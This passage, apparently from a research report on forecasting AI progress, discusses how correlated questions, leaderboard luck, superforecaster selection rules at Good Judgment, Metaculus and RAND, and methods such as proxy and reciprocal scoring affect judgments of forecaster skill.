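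Forecasting researchers often assume that questions resolve independently, even when they may be related. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench's significance tests make this assumption and may overstate confidence, but they think the variety of its topics eases the concern somewhat. A question set about AI alone lacks that variety. Mühlbacher and Scoblic made the same assumption when they defended Metaculus against a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no AI questions. They simulated the outcomes many times, resolving each question independently with the probability the community had given it. In these simulations, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. If the outcomes of the 64 questions are correlated, chance could probably move the score further than the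 simulations suggest, which weakens the evidence both that the community was well calibrated and that it beat a constant forecast of 50%.

### How a bullish forecaster can look skilled

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) has a simple model of the problem, which adapts easily to AI. Suppose the coming period has an equal chance of being fast or slow. In a fast period each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes, and in a slow one it has a one-third chance. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so the right forecast for every question is 50%. The expected Brier scores are:

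| Forecast on every question | Fast period | Slow period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (bull) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33% (bear) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The bull scores 0.03 worse on average than the person who says 50%, but 0.03 better in a fast period. With 250 questions from that period, the bull's lead has about an 80% chance of being significant on the ordinary test. Although the correlation in this example is only 0.11, the 250 questions provide as much information as fewer than nine independent ones.

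A forecaster who says 50% never has the best expected score in either kind of period. In a large enough field, somebody will have bet on whichever kind arrives. A sincere but overconfident opinion about AI has the same effect as a deliberate attempt to game the contest.

### How Metaculus weights related questions

Metaculus deals with correlation by giving related questions less weight. In the method it published in 2024, an independent question has a weight of 1. A repeat of an earlier question gets ½, a second repeat ⅓, and so on. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question's weight is

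Weight = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three such questions get a weight of 0.5 each and count as 1.5 in total. Six count as 2.4, and 64 count as about six. Unlike the effective number of questions, this total has no ceiling. The two are equal at a correlation of 0.5 for a group of three, but at only about 0.16 for a group of 64, so the formula gives large groups more total weight than a fixed correlation would. Metaculus proposed the formula as reasonable for small groups and accepts that people may disagree about the right weights.

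The weights considerably changed the interim rankings in Metaculus' 2024 bot tournament. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite having forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus also uses the sum of the weights instead of n when calculating the standard error, which widens the confidence intervals.

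Metaculus compared these t-test intervals with intervals from bootstrapping, which redraws questions at random from the existing results and recalculates the lead each time. For a bot with a total weight of only five questions, bootstrapping gave an interval from −4 to 10, while the t-test gave −115 to 130. Metaculus adopted the t-test because it was more conservative. Bootstrapping can only reuse results already in the sample, so if a bot happens to win all five of its questions, every redraw will also show it winning.

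By spring 2026 Metaculus applied weights only to some of the questions that only bots had answered. The 99 questions used to compare bots with Pro Forecasters, which Metaculus had sampled at random from each week's list, all had a weight of 1. Removing the weights from the bot-only questions left the same ten bots on top and swapped only 8th and 10th place. This result is reassuring for a tournament that covers elections, petrol prices and the weather, but it is weak evidence about an AI tournament, where a benchmark question and a revenue question may look unrelated but depend on the same progress. Metaculus says that its method does not capture all the correlation between questions.

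### Evidence that separates skill from a general lean

Adding more benchmark questions does little to separate skill from luck, but changing the mix of questions can help a lot. If fast progress always makes the answer Yes, someone who gives high probabilities to everything will look bullish about AI. Wording half the questions so that fast progress makes the answer No reveals this habit. It doesn't catch forecasters who really are bullish about AI, because they will give the reworded questions low probabilities and still score well in a year when progress is fast.

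To test forecasters who expect fast AI progress, a platform needs questions on which they disagree with one another, such as which of two benchmarks AI models will score 90% on first, or whether the leading company's advantage will grow or shrink. AI outcomes have also surprised people in both directions. The group in the 2025 survey guessed too low on revenue but, as the AI Futures Project notes, too high on how much the public would care about AI. Someone who had raised every forecast would have done better on revenue but worse on public concern.

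Results from several periods also help, because luck partly changes from one period to the next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends this but adds that the forecasts must also be made on different dates. Forecasts about 2027 and 2028 made in the same week may rest on the same guess about AI. If each period has 40 questions with a correlation of 0.2, and the periods are independent, detecting an advantage of 0.02 would take nearly 100 periods, and detecting one of 0.10 would take about four. A few years of results can therefore reveal large differences between forecasters on AI questions, but not small ones.

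Even results from separate years may not be independent. Someone who has correctly predicted fast AI progress three years in a row may understand AI better than others, or may have held one opinion that stayed right during one long acceleration. This is a practical concern because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, for reasons still in dispute.

Another approach is to remove a person's general lean and score what remains. First, word every question so that Yes means faster progress. Then convert each forecast to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a shift near 50% is comparable with one near 95%. The person's lean is the average gap between their log odds and the crowd's. Subtract it from each of their forecasts, convert back to probabilities and score the results. For example, Cara is more bullish than the crowd on all three of the questions below, while Dev is more bullish only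 on the second:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Cara | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Cara, lean removed | 60% | 47% | 77% |
| Dev | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Dev, lean removed | 42% | 81% | 59% |

Cara's forecasts are almost identical to the crowd's once her lean is removed. If all three events happen, she will beat the crowd easily, but only because of a single opinion about the pace of AI. Dev thinks the second event is much more likely than the others, and the adjusted score tests that opinion.

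The adjustment has a drawback, since the pace of progress may be the most important thing to get right about AI. A forecaster who correctly expected fast progress deserves some credit for it, so it makes sense to look at both the ordinary and the adjusted score. Someone with a good ordinary score and a mediocre adjusted one judged the overall pace well, but has not shown much ability to tell which developments will come first.

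### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

A test designed to compare two forecasters can easily mistake luck for skill when someone applies it to the winner of a large contest. The 2025 survey had about 400 participants. Among 400 equally skilled people, about ten will beat the average by more than 1.96 standard errors, and the best will be about three standard errors ahead. On 40 independent questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, luck alone would give the best forecaster a Brier lead of about 0.07.

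Skill is also hard to tell from luck in small contests that ask few questions. With 200 forecasters and 10 questions, the top three may owe as much to luck as to skill, according to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021). MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 over a colleague who copied the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

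Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 contestants and 100 questions, where contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won. This happens because near-perfect forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same scores, while less accurate forecasters' scores are more scattered. If every event is a coin toss, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 0.25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random has a slightly worse expected score of 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 0.25 over 100 questions. With enough such people in the contest, one of them will probably win.

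When Aldous made the typical errors larger, from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. This version is probably closer to AI forecasting, where even the best forecasters are unlikely to be near the true probabilities. Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent errors, which he calls unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

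One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of forecasters grows. Holm's method, one of two corrections offered in the software library *evalci* (2026), requires the strongest of 400 results to pass a 0.0125% threshold instead of 5%. Each following result is tested against a slightly looser threshold until one fails. To have an 80% chance of passing the first threshold, a forecaster with a true 0.02 advantage needs about 1,230 independent questions, compared with 440 at the 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Dominus used a correction of this kind on 527 ForecastBench entries. Two had significantly beaten the market price on an ordinary test, but neither result was significant after the correction, while 442 entries were still significantly worse than the market.

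A simpler remedy is to choose the winners on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus picks its bot team using questions that the Pro Forecasters didn't answer, then compares the two teams on the questions they share. Any luck that helped a bot qualify doesn't count in the comparison, provided the two sets are independent. Two sets of AI questions from the same year would not be independent, since a forecaster who is bullish on AI could do well on both because progress was fast that year. In an earlier round, Metaculus ranked bots by the lower end of their confidence intervals, which makes it harder for a bot to reach the top on a few lucky answers.

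### Shrinking a score

People at the top of a leaderboard usually do less well the next time. This is regression to the mean. Their first scores included both skill and unusually good luck, and only the skill carries over. The size of the drop depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences in skill:

Reliability = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance from luck)

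The best estimate of someone's skill is the group average plus their lead over it multiplied by the reliability. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose true skill has a standard deviation of 0.02 in Brier terms, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. For someone who finished 0.05 ahead of the average:

| Track record | Reliability | Estimated true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 440 independent questions | 0.89 | 0.044 |
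| 40 independent questions | 0.42 | 0.021 |
| 40 questions with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

The formula shrinks a lead on 40 related AI questions almost to zero. It also helps to compare people with records of different lengths. Someone who leads by 0.03 over 440 independent questions has an estimated true lead of 0.027, which is larger than the 0.021 estimated for someone who leads by 0.05 over 40 independent questions.

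Nobody knows the true variance of skill, so analysts estimate reliability from the scores themselves. A common method is to split the questions in half at random and see how closely people's scores on the two halves agree. For AI questions from a single year, this overstates reliability, because someone who expects fast progress will do well on both halves if progress was fast that year. The correlation between people's scores in different years is a better guide. If it is 0.4, a forecaster who was 0.05 ahead of the average in the first year should expect to be about 0.02 ahead in the second.

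The best evidence that high scores can last comes from geopolitics. Aldous quotes Mellers and colleagues, who reported in 2015 that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. Luck can't easily explain that record, but the organisers had also put the top performers into elite teams, and teamwork may have raised their scores enough to hide some of the regression.

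## How platforms choose their top forecasters

The Good Judgment Project chose its first superforecasters by ranking people at the end of a forecasting season and taking roughly the top 2%. Good Judgment, Metaculus and RAND later made their own rules, which differ in how long a record they require and how much weight they give to factors other than accuracy. None of the three organizations selects forecasters based on their performance on AI questions alone.

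### The first superforecasters

The tournament's first season ran from September 2011 to April 2012. It began with 2,246 people, according to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. The project randomly assigned them to twelve groups, which differed in training and in whether members worked alone, saw other people's forecasts, worked in teams or traded on a prediction market. After the season, the project selected the top five from each group, 60 people in all.

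Choosing within groups kept the comparison fair, because some groups had advantages that others lacked. But it also meant that the first 60 superforecasters weren't necessarily the 60 best scorers. Someone who came sixth in a strong group missed out, even if they had a better score than people who qualified from a weaker one. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains that the project ranked people by Brier score if they stated probabilities and by earnings if they traded. Three of the twelve groups were markets, so 15 of the 60 presumably qualified on trading profit.

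Forecasters earned the title on a fairly short record. Only 85 questions counted towards first-season scores, and participants had to answer only 25 a year to get paid, though most answered considerably more. The US intelligence community chose the questions, which covered subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objects to describing this as a discovery that 2% of people are superforecasters, since that suggests a natural gap between them and everyone else. The objection is fair because the project decided how many people to take, and those who just missed the cut were probably about as good as those who just made it. A cut-off can still be useful without a gap. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with the resources follow much the same procedure, starting with thousands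 of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%.

### Whether the lead lasted

For the second season, the project put the 60 into five elite teams of 12. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that experts whom the project informally consulted disagreed about what would happen. Some said the winners had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average, or that the title would go to their heads. Others expected intelligence and past success to predict future success, and thought working with other top performers would help further.

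The optimists were right. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the group regressed to the mean. They compared forecasts made at different stages of a question's life, using questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Second-season Brier scores | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
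| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These scores use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

At every stage, the superforecasters beat trained people who worked alone by 0.17. Ordinary trained teams beat those people by 0.02 in the first week and by 0.08 later. Ordinary teamwork therefore seems to explain less than half of the superforecasters' lead. The rest could come from their own skill, unusually good teammates, encouragement from the title or harder work.

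The first-week scores also partly address the worry that people could improve their rank by waiting for more information before they forecast. If the superforecasters had mostly qualified by waiting, they would probably not have had such a large lead in the first week of a question. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. Few questions tested the longer horizon, though, because questions in the first two seasons were open for 102 days on average and 418 at most.

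The experiment can't show how much of the lead came from selection alone. The project assigned training and teamwork at random, but it put all 60 of its chosen forecasters into elite teams, leaving none in ordinary teams for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned experiments to find out how superforecasters would have done without the label, and how regular forecasters would have done if told they were "late bloomers". A steady group average can also hide individual changes, since some members may have dropped back while others improved.

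Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that the project partly discovered its superforecasters and partly created them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* summarises the differences the researchers found. Superforecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge, were more competitive, and were more willing to change their minds when new evidence came in. They also shared more news with their teammates and asked them more questions. Their lasting lead is good evidence that a high rank on geopolitical questions predicts a high rank on similar questions over the next year or two, at least for people who go on to work in strong teams.

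### Talent, training and teamwork

The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the rival research teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues estimate what contributed to this:

| Source of improvement | Approximate gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% | Forecasters in rival research programmes |
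| Training | 10% | Forecasters without training |
| Teams or prediction markets | 10% | Forecasters working alone |
| Better ways of combining forecasts | 35% | A simple average |

Each gain is measured against its own comparison group, so the gains aren't shares of a single total. The training took only about 45 minutes, yet people who had it were still more accurate months later. The largest gain came from an algorithm that gave more weight to better forecasts and pushed the combined probability further from 50%.

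The 2014 figures in the table can't settle whether to choose better forecasters or a better algorithm for combining forecasts, even though they seem to favor the algorithm by a wide margin. The 10% for recruitment describes the project's whole pool of volunteers, not the 60 people it picked from that pool. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite later research in which forecasters' skill may have mattered more to a crowd's accuracy than the method of collecting or combining their forecasts.

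### Joining through Good Judgment Open

Since the IARPA tournament ended, Good Judgment has recruited superforecasters from Good Judgment Open. The pseudonymous prediction-market user Bayesian quotes the company's rules in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. Every autumn, Good Judgment looks for candidates who have forecast on at least 100 questions, which can be spread over several years. It looks most closely at their average accuracy score per closed question, but also considers the quality of their comments and how well they get on with others. People who consistently beat the crowd may get a trial engagement with a three-month probation.

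The Relative Brier Score used to be called the accuracy score. Good Judgment Open calculates it by subtracting the crowd's median from a person's average daily Brier score, then multiplying the difference by the share of days on which that person had a forecast. Lower scores are better. The multiplication reduces the benefit of waiting, because someone who beats the crowd by 0.10 but joins halfway through a question gets −0.05 instead of −0.10.

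Good Judgment requires good comments because its clients want to know the reasons for a forecast. The requirement may also improve accuracy a little. In the tournament's ordinary teams, people who commented more had slightly better Brier scores, with correlations of −0.19 in the first season and −0.22 in the second. But the number of comments accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores, which is too little for comments to replace a record of accuracy, and it doesn't measure how well people reasoned.

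Good Judgment's chief executive, Hatch, insists that other platforms' top forecasters are not superforecasters. His *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes superforecasting as a team-based process that combines the views of a diverse group. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for using forecasts by superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated. The criticism has some force, because most of the evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over time comes from people who worked in teams. But this also means that a buyer who hires one superforecaster for a private opinion has weaker evidence of accuracy than a buyer who hires a team.

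### Metaculus Pro Forecasters

Metaculus has given different accounts of its standard over the years. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, says in *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* that a Pro Forecaster needs scores in the top 2% of all users, and that Metaculus had recruited about two dozen. Metaculus published more demanding figures in a July 2026 reply to Hatch. Every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro had more than 900. Metaculus estimated that every current Pro had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform or higher, and that the median Pro was closer to the top 0.02%.

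These percentages are much smaller than the Good Judgment Project's 2%, but the two pools are very different. Anyone can open a Metaculus account and make a few casual predictions, while the project's volunteers had degrees and had already taken two hours of tests. If the 0.1% refers to each person's best-ever rank, it is also easier to reach than a top 0.1% rank over a whole career.

The number of questions is more informative. With the earlier illustrative figures for skill and luck, the reliability of a person's score on independent questions (the share of the variation that comes from real skill) would be:

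| Length of record | Questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for payment in the original tournament | 25 | 0.31 |
| All of the tournament's first season | 85 | 0.60 |
| Good Judgment Open's minimum | 100 | 0.64 |
| The shortest record of any Metaculus Pro | 176 | 0.76 |
| The median Metaculus Pro | 900 | 0.94 |

On this measure, the typical Pro's record is much better evidence of individual skill than one season of the original tournament. Superforecasters have a different advantage, because researchers picked them first and then published their results from later seasons, while the figures for Metaculus Pros describe the records they already had when they were chosen. A long record can also hide a recent decline, since 900 questions may go back many years.

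AI questions count towards a Pro's record just as questions about elections or disease do. Three of the Pros are introduced on Metaculus's website, and all three list AI among the subjects they have worked on. One of them, Peter Wildeford, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, so he could reasonably count as a domain expert too. Clients also get written reasoning with each Pro's forecasts. None of this shows how well a Pro has done on AI. A client who cares about AI would need that Pro's scores on AI questions and the number of different developments those questions covered.

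### RAND's Pro Forecasters

RAND's programme, now closed, had the clearest rule for losing the title. The site began as Foretell at Georgetown University and became INFER at the University of Maryland before RAND launched it under its own name in September 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). It was still resolving questions in July 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's read-only archive preserves 298 scored questions and the leaderboards from seven seasons.

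The Pro programme initially chose most members for their accuracy and participation in the previous season. It reserved 10 to 15 places for people who had proved themselves on other sites, according to INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022). By 2023 there were 85 Pros, and a new "All Stars" tier recognised ten of them for accuracy and engagement. Several Pros were also active superforecasters, so counting endorsements from superforecasters and RAND Pros separately may count the same person twice.

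Under the later rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, outsiders could qualify with either a top-50 rank on a site such as Metaculus or professional expertise in a priority subject. The second route required no forecasting experience, so Pro status didn't guarantee a track record. Pros earned $200 a month for eight to ten hours' work. They kept their status for the season as long as they forecast often enough, apparently regardless of accuracy, and might then be invited back.

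The Pros' results were good but not as strong as INFER suggested. INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023) describes the Pros as consistently more accurate than the crowd, but only three of the site's ten most accurate forecasters in 2022 were Pros. That is probably still more than chance would produce if Pros were a small minority of users. The Pros also made most of the site's forecasts, so part of their success may have come from being paid to spend time forecasting.

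### Selecting people for AI questions

The RAND site had an Artificial Intelligence challenge alongside others on Iran, the war in Ukraine and diplomacy. Good Judgment Open also groups its questions into themed challenges, and Metaculus groups some of its questions into themed tournaments. All three have published rankings for these groups, so a platform could easily give its top AI forecasters a separate title.

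A title for top AI forecasters would need to be based on more than one season's results, because a platform that took the top 2% after a year of fast progress might mainly get people who always expect fast progress. Selecting on many subjects avoids this problem, but the winners may not know anything useful about AI. A platform could reduce both problems by first requiring a strong record across many subjects, then choosing among those people based on several years of AI results.

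LEAP, a panel devoted to AI, did not choose its superforecasters for their accuracy on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) defines superforecasters as people who were in the top 2% in any one year of IARPA's tournament, or whom Good Judgment later added for their accuracy on Good Judgment Open. Most superforecasters qualified through the tournament, so their qualifying season was at least ten years old when LEAP began in June 2025. The definition does not require anyone to qualify again.

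The record of LEAP's superforecasters comes from geopolitical questions that resolved before modern chatbots existed. LEAP also asks panellists to forecast individually, whereas the published evidence that superforecasters kept their lead comes from people in elite teams. The superforecasters do seem to put effort into the surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that 47% of their written explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the domain experts'.

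LEAP used track records in another way for its survey of the general public, who expected slower AI progress than the experts did on most questions. To check whether careless or confused answers could explain this, the researchers compared members of the public in the upper and lower halves of the accuracy range, based on their forecasts in other studies. Neither group systematically expected faster progress than the other. Carelessness is therefore probably not the main reason for the gap, though the comparison can't show whether the public or the experts are right about AI.

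## Spotting good forecasters before any question has resolved

New forecasters have no track record, and people who forecast long-run AI questions may not acquire one for years. Researchers call this the cold start problem. They have tried to solve it by giving people reasoning tests, comparing their forecasts with other people's, and looking for signs of skill in their forecasts and explanations. These methods detect skill on short-run questions about politics and economics, but they are better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones, and the main studies did not focus on AI.

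### Testing the person

In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. They report that it explains 75% of the variance in average accuracy between forecasters (a correlation of 0.87). A figure this high means the test ranks people in roughly the right order, not that 75% of their forecasts are right.

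The 75% figure appears to come from the project's main study of 1,194 people. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues used participants' answers from some forecasting rounds to predict their accuracy in others. To compare errors on prices with errors on percentages, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the series' past values, so a miss of 20 cents on a price with a standard deviation of 10 cents counts as 2. The first and last rounds were about a month apart, and one question was about the annual rise in US food prices in May 2024. The 75% therefore seems to describe accuracy on near-term statistics. Nobody knows how much the test would explain on AI questions that take years to resolve.

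The percentage also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a platform gives it only to strong candidates, whose scores have a tenth of the original group's variance. If the unexplained variance stays at 0.25, the test explains 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.25) = 23% of the variance in their accuracy.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a platform and 20 of them are of superforecaster standard. Keeping everyone above the 75th percentile would cut the list to about 260 people but lose about 7 of the 20. The paper also reports that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. This is surprising, because the original tournament gave the title to only about 2% of its forecasters. Skill may be more common than that cut-off suggests, or questions about next month's statistics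 may give superforecasters little chance to use their other strengths, such as following the news and updating their forecasts.

The test's forecasting questions take weeks to resolve, so only the reasoning tasks give an immediate result. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) checked how well these tasks work on their own. They first gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of tasks that produced 20 scores, plus 15 forecasting questions on topics such as economics, politics and entertainment. In the main study, 1,194 participants answered 36 questions. The correlation between reasoning scores and accuracy was about 0.67, which means the scores explained about 45% of the variance in accuracy, well short of 75%.

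Shorter sets of tasks lose surprisingly little, as the results for the first 170 people show:

| Scores used | Minutes | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 103 | 0.70 |
| Eight of the most informative | 38 | 0.67 |
| Six of the quickest and most informative | 17 | 0.61 |

One of the best tasks takes two or three minutes and tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10. Scores on this task alone had a correlation above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong, was also good. One of the least informative measures tested whether people know how reliable their general knowledge is.

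Merkle and colleagues model a person's expected score on each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

Here θ is the person's overall proficiency (0 is average), β is how easy the task is, and α is how sharply it separates people. For an easy task with β = 3 and α = 2, the formula gives 0.27 for a very weak candidate (θ = −2), 0.73 for a weak one (θ = −1), 0.95 for an average one and 0.99 for a strong one (θ = 1). The task separates the two weak candidates well but barely separates the average candidate from the strong one. Most of the real tasks were also more informative about people below the average.

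An adaptive test starts everyone on the task that is most informative about an average person. It then estimates each person's proficiency and chooses the most informative remaining task for someone at that level. When Merkle and colleagues simulated this procedure with data from their first study, the correlation with accuracy levelled off after about an hour. Most people would have received the tasks in much the same order, so a fixed list would do nearly as well.

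Reasoning tests become less useful once results come in. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA tournament with 188 geopolitical questions. Before it began, 1,939 volunteers spent an average of about 51 minutes on tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. Intelligence, particularly numerical reasoning, was among the traits that predicted accuracy. Traits were useful while little other information existed, but past performance became the better predictor as questions resolved. A good test score also doesn't mean that someone will do the work, as only 559 of the volunteers went on to forecast.

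In their rough ranking of five signs of skill, Atanasov and Himmelstein put traits fourth, after past accuracy, closeness to other people's forecasts and behaviour on the platform, and ahead of expertise. The much higher correlations in Merkle and colleagues' study are probably due partly to its design, since everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. The participants may also have varied more in ability than tournament volunteers do.

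### Comparing people with the crowd

Proxy scoring uses the crowd's forecast as a stand-in for the truth. If a forecaster says p and the crowd says c, the simplest proxy score is (p − c)², and lower is better. Another version, the expected Brier score, is the Brier score the forecaster would get on average if the crowd's probability were correct. It equals the simple score plus c(1 − c), which is the same for everyone who answers the question, so both versions rank them the same way.

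In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho tested the method around the 2020 US election. They asked 12 questions about the economy, politics and COVID-19 in five rounds, three weeks apart. Of 406 participants, 175 took part in every round. Their average expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with their real Brier scores.

That correlation compares two scores for the same forecasts, so an accurate crowd would produce it almost automatically. A harder test is whether proxy scores on some questions predict accuracy on others. The study, published as *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (2023), split 11 of the questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores from one group predicted real accuracy on the other almost as well as real scores did. A single person with a top proxy score was also about as accurate as the average of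 a much larger group. This seems to be mainly because the method screens out people who make large errors.

The result depends on having a good crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an AI milestone a 40% chance, while Ella says 30% and Farid says 60%. Ella is closer to the crowd, so she gets the better proxy score. Their expected real Brier scores depend on the true probability:

| | Proxy score | Expected Brier if 40% is right | Expected Brier if 80% is right |
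|---|---|---|---|
| Ella (30%) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Farid (60%) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Proxy scoring picks the better forecaster if the crowd is right, but the wrong one if the true probability is 80%. Farid deserves the better score whenever the true probability is above 45%, halfway between the two forecasts, so proxy scoring picks the wrong forecaster if the crowd is even slightly more than five points too low.

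Asking more questions helps only if the crowd's errors vary in direction. Let d be the gap between a forecaster's probability and the true one, and e the same gap for the crowd. Then

(p − c)² = (d − e)² = d² − 2de + e²

The first term is what an evaluator wants to know, and the last is the same for everyone. If a forecaster's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the middle term averages out over many questions. If the forecaster and the crowd both usually guess too low, the product de is positive and the forecaster's proxy score improves. Proxy scoring therefore rewards people for sharing the crowd's bias. This is a serious problem for AI questions, because forecasters have repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, and someone who rightly disagreed would have looked inaccurate.

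Atanasov and Himmelstein describe two possible remedies. One is surrogate scoring, which estimates the crowd's bias and corrects for it. In the example, an evaluator who knew that the crowd was usually 20 points too low would compare forecasts with 60% instead of 40%, and Farid would come out ahead. But if the bias is estimated from questions that resolved during a slow period of AI progress, the correction could be wrong for a fast one.

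The other remedy is to use a more accurate group, such as superforecasters, as the reference. It is unclear whether this would help with AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI and other long-term risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

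Proxy scoring also works only if forecasters haven't seen the crowd's answer, because anyone can get a perfect score by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A model that only repeated those prices would have had nearly the same correlation.

### Predicting what a skilled group will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose asking people to predict other forecasters' answers. They divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. Because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, the method works even for questions that will never resolve.

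It is supposed to produce honest forecasts because the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth (with weight α) and partly about matching the group (with weight π). The best forecast is then

f = (α × best guess at the truth + π × best guess at the group's average) / (α + π)

If forecasters expect the group to be unbiased, their guess at the right answer matches their guess at the group's average, and the reward doesn't distort their answers. But if Farid believes 60% is right and expects the others to average 40%, a reward that weights the two equally makes 50% his best answer instead of his own 60%.

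Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and propose using forecasters who everyone knows have strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect a biased group. On AI questions, however, some people think even forecasters with excellent general records are biased, and those people would have a reason to shade their answers.

Private information causes a similar difficulty. An employee of an AI company who knew the results of an unreleased model would do best to ignore them if nobody on the other team could know them. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with facts that anyone could find, such as those in an obscure newspaper article, but not with company secrets.

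The teams could also agree on a lazy answer. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them could gain by changing their answer alone. In the model, one participant who always works hard is enough to prevent this, provided the others know about that participant. In practice, organisers also have to keep friends on opposite teams from discussing their answers.

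The main experiment took place in June 2021. The researchers recruited 1,284 people through an online survey service and asked them ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters by Brier score would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a random draw. In the results, lower numbers are better:

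| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These are each group's median errors, standardised against the control group. Reciprocal and Brier scoring did about equally well on the middle estimate, the value a forecaster thought the result was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Brier scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage across the full range, from each forecaster's 5% estimate to their 95% estimate.

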